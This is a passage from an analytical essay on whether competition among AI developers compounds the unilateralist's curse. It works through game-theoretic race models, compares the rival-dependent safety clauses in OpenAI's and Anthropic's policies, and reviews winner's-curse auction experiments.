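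Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains εse/μ. Its AI is also more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

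s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if μ is at least en. Extra teams lead to less safety because they reduce the cost of cutting corners. A team with many rivals will probably not win, so it has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be.

The table gives the chance of a disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
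|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

Enmity never reduces the danger in this model, whatever the teams know. Adding teams increases the danger if every team knows all the capabilities, or if no team knows any and μ is below e × n. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, provided that capability matters enough. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of a disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only teams that know they are weak take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

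Knowing about capabilities is dangerous because it lets a team see when cutting corners would be worth the risk. Complete ignorance is always safest. Public knowledge is the most dangerous case in the table, but it can be safer than private knowledge when enmity (e) and the importance of capability (μ) are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 66.7% with public knowledge and 77.8% with private knowledge. These results concern knowledge of how advanced each team is. Developers can pool evidence about whether a step is dangerous, the remedy for the curse, without revealing how close they are to finishing.

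In all three cases, the teams give up safety even though none of them misjudges the risk. The most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full care.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied a longer race, in which two states learn over time and choose when to deploy a risky technology. They also found that enmity only ever raises the risk, but the effect of a close race depends on the rivals. If they are bitter enemies and the trailing state is fairly capable, that state gambles on an unsafe version, and the risk falls once it catches up. If they are less hostile, or the trailing state is hopelessly behind, it holds back, and the risk is higher when the two are level. Safety research can also backfire, because a state may respond to a somewhat safer technology by deploying a more powerful and dangerous version of it.

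### A disaster that waiting cannot prevent

Tan modelled a preemption race, in which whoever acts first takes most or all of the prize. The first of two players to deploy an advanced AI pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a gain G, of which the other player receives a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

First to deploy: (1 − S)πG − (1 − π)D − I

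Second: SπG − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better than going second if

G > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. But it does affect whether going first is worth anything at all, which requires

G > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose that I is 10, D is 100, the system is 80% likely to be safe and the winner takes everything. Each player then prefers going first to going second if G exceeds 12.5, but going first has a positive expected value only if G exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", where each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. At G = 25, for example, a player expects −10 if it goes first and −20 if its rival does.

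If the catastrophe becomes twice as bad, the suicide region stretches from 12.5 to 62.5. Tan concludes that "warning shots", smaller disasters that reveal the danger, would not slow the race unless they led to rules that changed the payoffs. They could even speed it up. Suppose each player believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%. Each then prefers to go first once G exceeds 6.25. If D doubles, each prefers to go first however small the gain. The two players cannot both be right about whose system is safer, so at least one is racing partly because of a mistake.

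### Liability and prize-sharing

One of Tan's remedies is to make whoever deploys first liable for an extra sum if the system fails. Only the first player would owe this sum, so it would not cancel. When the winner takes everything, a liability of 2D delays deployment until the two players' combined expected benefit from it is at least zero. In the example, a liability of 200 raises the required gain from 12.5 to 62.5.

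Nobody could collect the money after an existential catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers post it in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. Tan admits that no company or state could post 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, but expects smaller sums to help too. The deposit could be much smaller than 2D. Tan's formula applies the penalty only if a developer's system fails, which happens 20% of the time in the example. If the developer lost its deposit for any uncertified deployment, a deposit of 40 would deter it as effectively as one of 200.

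The other remedy is to share the prize. Developers could agree to a "windfall clause", a promise to distribute very large profits from AI. To delay deployment as much as the liability of 2D does, the second player's share has to be at least

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

This is 40% in the example and approaches 50% as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan recommends combining the two remedies, because a developer that would otherwise lose everything to its rival might accept the liability in order to win.

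Gan found that complete openness would also remove the advantage of moving faster. If every developer published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead. Each would also bear all the extra risk from its own research, because that research would advance everyone's models equally. In Gan's model, developers would then slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Actual open releases are not completely open, because they come late and leave out some research.

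### The ratchet

Armstrong and colleagues noted that a race that takes some time has a "ratchet effect", in which each team keeps reducing its precautions slightly. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the paper, has since described how a developer that takes the danger seriously might see this. Such a developer treats the risk from its rivals as given and weighs only the risk it would add against the advantage it would gain. Once it acts, its rivals treat the added risk as given too.

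Suppose five developers are equally advanced, and each can take a step, such as skipping a month of testing, that puts it ahead until the others do the same. Each would lose 1,000 in a disaster. A temporary lead is worth 30, but a developer that is left behind loses 60, since a company with outdated models may lose its customers and even go bankrupt.

If each step adds a 2% risk of disaster, it adds 20 to the expected loss of the developer who takes it. One developer takes a step to gain a lead worth 30, and the other four follow to avoid losing 60. They are level again, but the chance of a disaster is 9.6%. The next step is as attractive as the first, so they all take another, and the chance rises to 18.3% after two rounds and 26.1% after three. By then nobody has a lead and each developer expects to lose about 261, although no single step added more than 20 to the expected loss of the developer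 who took it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some support for this pattern. Players based their choices partly on their position in the race and partly on what their opponent had just done. However, they were playing a simplified game and did not risk losing a company.

### How one developer's error spreads

Now suppose that each step adds a 4% risk of disaster, and that the developer who takes it loses 40 as a result. A lead is worth less than that, so if all five developers judge the risk correctly, none of them takes the step. But one mistakenly believes that the step adds only 2%, and takes it. The other four judge the risk correctly but follow anyway, because losing 40 is better than losing 60. The chance of a disaster rises to 18.5%, though the mistaken developer's step alone would have added only 4%.

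Under rivalry, one agent's error can change what it is rational for everyone else to do, even if they recognise it as an error. In the plain curse, an error leads to one harmful act, and the others have no reason to copy it. I think this difference is the best argument that competition compounds the curse. In this example, the danger would be zero without the error and 4% without the fear of being left behind.

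The effect depends on how risky the step is, as the table shows for a single round.

| True risk of each step | Chance of disaster if all five judge correctly | Chance of disaster if one developer believes the step adds 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% (all five act) | 9.6% (all five act) |
| 4% | 0% (nobody acts) | 18.5% (all five act) |
| 8% | 0% (nobody acts) | 8.0% (only the mistaken developer acts) |

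If the step adds 2% to the danger, every developer would have taken it even if no one had made an error. If it adds 8%, the other four would rather fall behind than take the risk, so the mistaken developer acts alone. Errors spread only when the risk is too high to accept for a lead but low enough to accept to avoid being left behind. In this example, the total danger is greater with steps that add 4% each than with steps that add 8%, because the other developers follow the mistaken one at 4%.

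The example also fits the earlier model of random errors. Suppose all five developers estimate the risk of the 4% step independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each takes the step unprompted if its estimate is below 3%. As with the mildly bad initiative, the chance of this is 15.9% for each developer and 57.8% for at least one of the five. If nobody copied anyone else, an average of 0.79 developers would take the step. If the rest always follow the first, the average is 2.9.

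Shared errors weaken this effect. If the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5, the average falls to 2.1. If all their errors are identical, it falls back to 0.79, because the developers all reach the same judgment and none acts only because a rival does. In the plain curse, the correlation does not affect the average.

### If the rival might hold back

Tan's result assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that otherwise nobody does. If the winner takes everything, a player should then deploy if

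G > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

The catastrophe cancels out completely only when q is 1. With the numbers used before, deploying requires a gain above 12.5 if the rival is certain to go ahead, but above 25 if the chance that it will is one half. In the second case, doubling the size of the catastrophe raises the required gain to 37.5. A larger catastrophe therefore deters a player that is unsure what its rival will do.

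Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, studied the choice of whether to start racing. In their model, two countries develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most work, at either a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives A and the other B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

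(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than that, neither country gains by accelerating alone.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so that the left side is 24, and let c be 40. If both countries keep to the normal pace, each expects 60. A country that accelerated alone would expect 44, so restraint is stable. If both accelerate, each expects 20. A country that slowed down alone would then expect −4, because c falls on both countries even if only one races, so racing is also stable. As in Tan's model, the shared loss cancels out, but only once the rival is already racing.

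Tan replies that the RAND model describes the situation before a race begins, whereas a player in the endgame should assume that its rival will accelerate. This defends the result only if the rival is certain to deploy. The RAND model also favours racing by assuming that a second country's acceleration adds no further risk, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of the model. If it did add risk, and the resulting loss exceeded 24 in the example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing.

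*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, describes the same structure and argues that the race becomes a "stag hunt" if the risk is high enough. Hunters in this game do best if they hunt a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if it doubts the others. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make a mutual pause stable. This threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, but a player that dreads losing will need more assurance that its rival has paused.

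Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, called the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. They argued that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race, such as the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing would be extremely dangerous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise suggested that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

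### Rivals who can respond

These models mostly treat the decision to race as a single choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If it does, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and this becomes more likely the further ahead the firm gets.

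If the risk is low, the only equilibrium found is for both firms to race. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are possible, and at high risk only restraint is. With restraint, a firm that is behind still races to catch up, but the leader pauses at a chosen distance beyond what is safe, and firms that are level pause together unless they have already gone too far. The firms show this restraint even though they care only about their own profits.

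This contradicts Tan's claim that a larger catastrophe does not deter action. The shared loss does not cancel out for a firm that is ahead, because its own speed determines how far the most advanced AI outpaces safety. Pausing therefore reduces a risk that the firm itself bears. Tan's players cannot reduce the risk by waiting, because waiting leaves the decision to a rival.

Rivals' ability to respond also weakens the ratchet. In the five-developer example, the mistaken developer estimates an expected loss of 20 from taking the step and a gain of 30 from the lead. If it expected the other four to follow, it would estimate a combined risk of 9.6% from all five steps, for an expected loss of about 96, and would hold back. Expecting the response would therefore prevent the spread even if the developer remained mistaken about the risk. The ratchet works on developers who overlook their rivals'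 response, or who expect to profit from a lead for long enough before the response comes.

Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival notices. They therefore favour transparency about internal capabilities, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues such knowledge makes disaster more likely. The results differ because the earlier model has only one round. A team that learns of a rival's strength can cut corners in response, but it cannot promise to slow down if the rival does.

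Rivals may not copy a developer's restraint as readily as its recklessness. In Gan's model, if one developer slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry achieves much less than it would under a rule binding everyone.

### Whether racing serves the racer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in no one's interest, not even the likely winner's. They were writing mainly about states. They started from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Only the ranking of these payoffs matters.

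They then lowered the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1. They argued that a race would increase several largely separate dangers, including loss of control, misuse and nuclear war. It would also make much safety research less useful, because discovering that a model is dangerous helps little if competition prevents anyone from stopping its release.

They also lowered the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead might not bring domination and a large one would be hard to keep if rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, so they concluded that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

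Their numbers don't quite support that conclusion. If the rival races, a side gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the rival holds back, it gets 3 either way, so it never does worse by racing. Their case therefore depends on their further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. If it does, restraint can be better because it makes the payoff of 3 more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took no position on what to do about a rival certain to race, a case they considered unrealistic, and warned that racing could create the rival it was meant to beat.

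If they are right about the payoffs and about this influence on rivals, well-informed rivals who trusted one another would hold back. Starting a race would then require some misjudgment. A developer might underestimate the risk, overestimate what winning would bring, or wrongly expect its rival to race. If it acts on that last mistake, the rival may start racing in response. Each side then correctly expects the other to race, and the race can continue without either being wrong about anything. A race would therefore not show that its participants were currently misjudging the danger.

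People who disagree about whether racing is rational disagree largely about how large the risk is and what rivals will do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. Probabilities that high would make mutual restraint stable if they thought catastrophe at least nine times as bad as winning is good. But these probabilities cover the development of advanced AI as a whole. A single release or a shortened test usually adds far less risk, so it is more likely to be a step that every developer would take even if none of them made an error.

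An error is most likely to spread through steps that careful developers would avoid without competition but would take to keep up with rivals. It is uncertain whether they would take such steps in practice, although several companies have adopted safety policies that take rivals' actions into account.

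## What developers' safety policies say about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy on the safeguards a model needs before they release it or, in some cases, develop it further. Each company writes its policy before it faces a particular decision, so the policy is some evidence of its action threshold. Both companies now make part of that threshold depend on what their rivals do.

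### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the OpenAI post that announced it, describes two levels of capability. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model, and also while it develops a Critical one.

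A section on "marginal risk" deals with rivals. Another frontier developer might build or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the danger to the world would then be greater whatever OpenAI did, and its own safeguards could prevent less of it. It may therefore adjust its requirements for that kind of ability, which in practice means lowering them, on four conditions:

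1. It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
2. It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Under these conditions, OpenAI cannot lower its safeguards merely because it fears that a rival will skimp on safety, and it cannot lower them all the way to the rival's level. If every developer followed the same rule, none could deliberately be the first to lower its safeguards. A decline could still begin if one developer honestly believed that weak safeguards were good enough, much as one developer's error prompted the other four to act in the earlier example.

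The fourth condition sets a floor, and the least careful rival determines how low it is. If the strength of developers' safeguards is normally distributed, the weakest of four rivals will on average be about 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, and the weakest of nine about 1.49. Adding rivals therefore tends to lower the floor, even if the typical rival is as careful as before.

The second condition is harder to apply because the clause does not define "meaningfully". If five developers each decided that one extra percentage point of risk was too little to matter, together they would add about five points.

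Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own safety leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor it considers is the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have reached the same level of capability. The four conditions do not apply to this assessment, although OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasoning for major deployments.

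The clause drew immediate criticism. Fortune (2025) reported objections, including a statement from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks.

OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with no such exception. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union and applies it alongside the older framework. Under the newer policy, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, whatever its rivals have done. How much this limits the adjustment clause depends on how much risk OpenAI counts as acceptable.

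The clause may change. In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capability, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. It had written in the April 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the 2025 framework when it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level.

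### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

Anthropic abandoned that approach on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The policy has one list of protections that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do, and another of more ambitious protections that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

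For less advanced models, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for all developers. It expects to meet its recommendation continuously for a model that could help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. The gap is wider for a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor malicious employees could use it to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic plans security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but it does not guarantee that these will be enough.

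The lists therefore come close to stating two standards, one that Anthropic would like every developer to meet and a lower one that it will meet even if no other developer does.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

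Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had found it unexpectedly hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had moved slowly on safety and were giving priority to competitiveness, and that the strictest safeguards might be more than any single company could achieve alone. On this last point it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the highest of its security standards as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

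Some of these difficulties would exist without competition. A company with no rivals would still struggle to interpret the biology tests, and it could not meet RAND's highest standard on its own. But it could wait until it had better tests or government help. Competition puts a company that waits at a disadvantage, so problems that might have led to a delay led to a change in the policy instead.

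### What Anthropic promises in three situations

An appendix to Anthropic's safety policy sets out what the company will do in three situations involving competitors. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it will delay a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
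| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed the competitors' overall level of protection | Yes, until it has done so |
| There is strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

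"Highly capable" here refers only to models that can automate AI research to the extent described above, by replacing the company's researchers or doubling the pace of progress. The promises to delay do not cover weaker models, even if they are dangerous in other ways.

Anthropic's promise to hold back when it is in the lead applies only if the lead is clear. A clear lead may be rare, since about ten developers are within a year of the frontier and can reach a level of capability privately before releasing anything. The promise also lapses when a rival catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms that catch up can pause together.

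When rivals are close, the second promise may apply, but only if all of them are careful and can prove it. One careless rival, or one too secretive for Anthropic to assess, is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. The chance of having at least one such rival grows with the number of rivals, by the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of meeting the condition, four rivals would all meet it 41% of the time, and nine rivals only 13% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgment.

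The third promise applies more widely, because only one competitor has to have done better and the model need not be highly capable. But it covers only improvements that Anthropic could make at about the same cost as the competitor.

None of the three covers a race in which several companies are level and at least one has weak safeguards. According to theory, this is when a developer has the strongest reason to lower its threshold. Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in such a race. In April 2026 it revised the policy to make clear that it could pause in situations outside the appendix, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so. That leaves the decision to the company's leaders at the time, when the pressure to continue may be greatest.

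Anthropic has set a procedure for going ahead in such a race. If it decides that the risk from AI across the industry is high but that its own models add little to it, it must publish an account of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can decide.

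In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi summed up the argument that a dangerous model adds little risk as "because you should see the other guy". But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was glad that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they added to everyone else's.

### Whether conditional safeguards mean a lower bar

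Critics can object that both policies let the least careful company set the standard for the rest. The companies respond that a safeguard achieves less when others lack it. This defence has some merit. If a rival has already released a model that can help people carry out cyberattacks, a second such model adds less harm than the first did. A developer that relaxes its requirements may then be using the same threshold, T, as before and correctly judging that releasing its model has become less harmful, which means that V* has risen.

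OpenAI's second condition fits this defence, because it forbids any adjustment that would meaningfully increase the overall risk. But the defence treats the rivals' risk as fixed, as each developer does in the ratchet described earlier. A developer can be right that its own decision has little effect while the industry as a whole becomes much more dangerous.

Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. In Gan's model, slowing down alone helps, though much less than a common rule would. A lone pause would do harm only if the developer's presence at the frontier reduced the danger from other developers by more than its own models added.

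Suppose that a developer's models add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, while its safety research and influence reduce the risk from its rivals by one point. If pausing ends both effects, the total risk falls by one point. The argument for continuing holds only if the research and influence reduce the risk by more than two points, and a company that sells AI has a commercial reason to believe that they do. Anthropic's required account of benefits at least lets others criticize this estimate.

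A better argument for making safeguards conditional is that a developer that promises to pause whatever happens gives its rivals no reason to be careful, because they would benefit from its restraint anyway. A developer that promises to match careful rivals rewards them for being careful. Its promise can also provide the assurance missing from the games where each side would hold back if it trusted the other. Anthropic hopes that such commitments will help avoid an inadvertent "race to the bottom".

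Anthropic's restraint can influence rivals only if they care about it and can see it. There is some evidence that developers imitate one another's safety measures. Anthropic reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. But publishing a policy is much easier than delaying a model, so this is weak evidence that they would also match a pause.

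The two companies' policies also differ in timing. OpenAI may lower its requirements only after it has confirmed that a rival acted without comparable safeguards. Anthropic gave up its general promise because of a prediction about its rivals, before the situation it feared had arisen. If the prediction is wrong, the change could help cause the behaviour it was meant to prepare for, because other developers now have less reason to expect Anthropic to hold back. OpenAI's approach is safer in this respect, but Anthropic's has the advantage of having warned everyone before the decision became urgent.

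Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether each case is adequate. With such a common standard, developers would not need to guess what their rivals will do.

### From policy to practice

Both companies have made their thresholds depend on what rivals do. OpenAI starts from a higher standard that it may lower if a rival behaves badly, and Anthropic starts from a lower one that it has promised to raise if its rivals are careful or far behind. This supports the premise that competition lowers thresholds, but it does not show that either company has released a model it would otherwise have held back. It also does not show how other frontier developers would act, and one of them could be the careless rival that both policies allow for.

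Anthropic's change of policy may not have lowered its real threshold. By its own account, the safeguards it had needed until then were a reasonable burden, and it rewrote the policy before its models reached the levels at which keeping the old promise might have become very burdensome. The policy's text doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept that promise. If it would have, the threshold has fallen; otherwise, the new policy describes the same threshold more accurately.

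Later events also show the limits of reading policies closely. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

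The records that the policies require would be better evidence than the policies themselves. If OpenAI acknowledged that it had lowered its safeguards because of a rival, or if Anthropic's board approved a model because it added little to a risk that was already high, outsiders would know that the company had seen the danger and gone ahead. Such records could show whether a company acted because it had a lower threshold for acting or because its estimate of the risk was optimistic.

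But the same requirements give a company a reason to avoid that admission. A developer that concludes its model is safe enough in absolute terms doesn't have to acknowledge anything publicly about a rival or hold a special board vote. When the evidence is ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its biology tests, an optimistic reading is also more convenient for the company. Pressure from rivals could then lead it to a more favourable estimate of the risk without any change to its official threshold.

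## Whether being first should make a developer more cautious

If several developers could have released a certain kind of model and none has, one of them may have found a reason not to. A developer about to go first should allow for that possibility, and give it more weight the more rivals it has. Competition would then make each developer more careful, whereas the argument for compounding depends on competition making them less careful.

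Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, worked out this idea for firms that care only about profit. Their model shows how far self-interest alone can protect against the curse.

### A race to invest in a doubtful project

In the model, n firms consider the same project, which is good for all of them with probability p0 and otherwise bad for all of them. Investing costs I, and a firm earns 1 only if it invests first and the project is good. Because I is larger than p0, investing is not worthwhile at the outset.

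Firms can wait and watch for bad news. If the project is bad, each firm independently discovers a failure at an average rate of λ per year, and if it is good, there are no failures. A single failure therefore proves that the project is bad, while a long period without one makes the firms more confident, but never certain, that it is good.

Suppose that every failure becomes public at once. The chance that n firms would watch a bad project for t years without seeing a failure is e^(−λnt). If they have seen none, they invest when

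p0 / (p0 + (1 − p0)e^(−λnt)) = I

The left side is both the probability that the project is good and the first firm's expected revenue. The firms therefore invest as soon as expected revenue covers the cost, which leaves an expected profit of zero. If they all planned to wait for a profit, any one of them could take all of it by investing slightly earlier.

For example, let p0 be 0.5, I be 0.8 and λ be 1 a year. Firms invest after 0.69 years if there are two of them and after 0.28 years if there are five. Five firms learn faster, but they invest correspondingly sooner, so in both cases they are 80% confident when they invest.

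### What a rival's silence implies

If firms keep their failures secret, each needs 1.39 years of its own observations to become 80% confident. If two firms both planned to invest on that date, the one that got the project should be only 70% confident, because it was more likely to get the project if its rival had seen a failure and dropped out. With five firms, the figure falls to 57%. This is the winner's curse, although there is no auction here.

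Bobtcheff and colleagues showed that rational firms respond by waiting. None invests before 1.39 years, and after that each chooses an unpredictable date, since a rival could move just ahead of a predictable one. As time passes, a firm gains confidence because it has seen no failure itself, but loses confidence because nobody else has invested. These effects cancel out, so whoever invests is still 80% confident and still expects no profit. More rivals delay the first investment. By the paper's formulas, if the project is good, there is an even chance that the first of two firms has invested by 1.67 years, and the first of five by 1.83 years.

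The table compares these cases with two others. In one, a firm has no rivals and values money a year from now 10% less than money today. In the other, competing firms keep failures secret and overlook what their rivals' silence implies, so they invest as soon as their own observations make them 80% confident.

| Firms | Typical date of first investment | Chance that the project is good if someone invests | Chance that a bad project goes ahead |
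|---|---|---|---|
| One, with no rivals | 3.78 years | 97.8% | 2.3% |
| Two, failures public | 0.69 years | 80% | 25% |
| Five, failures public | 0.28 years | 80% | 25% |
| Two, failures secret, firms allow for silence | 1.67 years | 80% | 25% |
| Five, failures secret, firms allow for silence | 1.83 years | 80% | 25% |
| Two, failures secret, firms ignore silence | 1.39 years | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Five, failures secret, firms ignore silence | 1.39 years | 56.7% | 76.3% |

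Firms that ignore silence reproduce the unilateralist's curse exactly. If a project is bad, each firm has a 25% chance of having seen no failure after 1.39 years, and the chance that at least one of n firms has seen none is 1 − 0.75^n.

In this model, adding a second firm raises the chance of a bad investment from 2.3% to 25%, even if both firms reason perfectly, because each risks being beaten if it waits. Adding more firms raises the chance further only if they ignore what they could infer from the others not having invested. Taking this into account keeps the curse from growing with the number of firms, but it doesn't reduce the harm from the race itself.

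### Harm that falls on others

The basic model has no victims outside the industry, but it is easy to add some. Suppose that a bad project, if it goes ahead, also does harm worth 4 to other people. Society then breaks even on the investment only if the probability p that the project is good satisfies

p − 0.8 − 4(1 − p) = 0

which gives 96%. The competing firms still invest at 80%, because they don't pay for the harm, and society loses 0.8 on average each time they do. Allowing for the winner's curse doesn't help, since it protects a firm only from its own losses. The well-meaning agents in Bostrom and colleagues' model, who raise their thresholds for the common good, would take the harm into account.

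The firm with no rivals waits until it is 97.8% confident, which happens to be confident enough for society as well. It ignores the harm too, but it can wait in order to protect its own 0.8.

That caution depends on how much a firm stands to lose. If investing cost 0.4 rather than 0.8, the project would look worthwhile from the start, and competing firms would invest on the first day without watching for failures. An AI developer that has finished training a model has already spent most of the money. Releasing the model costs little more, unless the developer expects a failure to bring lawsuits or drive away customers. The winner's curse is therefore a stronger reason for caution before an expensive training run than before a release.

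AI developers also have more trouble interpreting a rival's silence than the firms in the model do. A rival that hasn't released a similar system may have found a danger, but it may also lack the computing power or prefer to work on something else. And if developers rely on the same tests, a rival's silence adds little to what a developer already knows.

### Whether bidders make the correction

Economists have tested whether people allow for the winner's curse by auctioning things that are worth the same to every bidder. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and paper clips. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates were too low on average, at $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, a loss of about $2 per jar.

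These students had no practice and were not told any results between auctions. In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) studied people who had taken part in at least one earlier series. Each bidder received a private estimate within a known distance of the item's true value, and the highest bidder paid their bid. After each auction, everyone saw all the bids, all the estimates and the true value.

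Someone who holds the highest of four estimates should subtract 60% of that known distance just to break even on average, and someone who holds the highest of seven should subtract 75%. So someone with more rivals should be more cautious about the item's value, as in the investment race.

The bidders instead bid more when they had more rivals. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, reported that winners in groups of three or four made an average profit of $4.32, compared with $7.48 if everyone had bid rationally. In groups of six or seven, winners lost an average of $0.54, when rational bidding would have earned them $4.82. The winning bid was too high to break even on average in 19% of the small auctions and 54% of the large ones. The average loss in the large groups was small enough to be due to chance, but a separate analysis confirmed that individuals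 raised their bids as the number of rivals grew.

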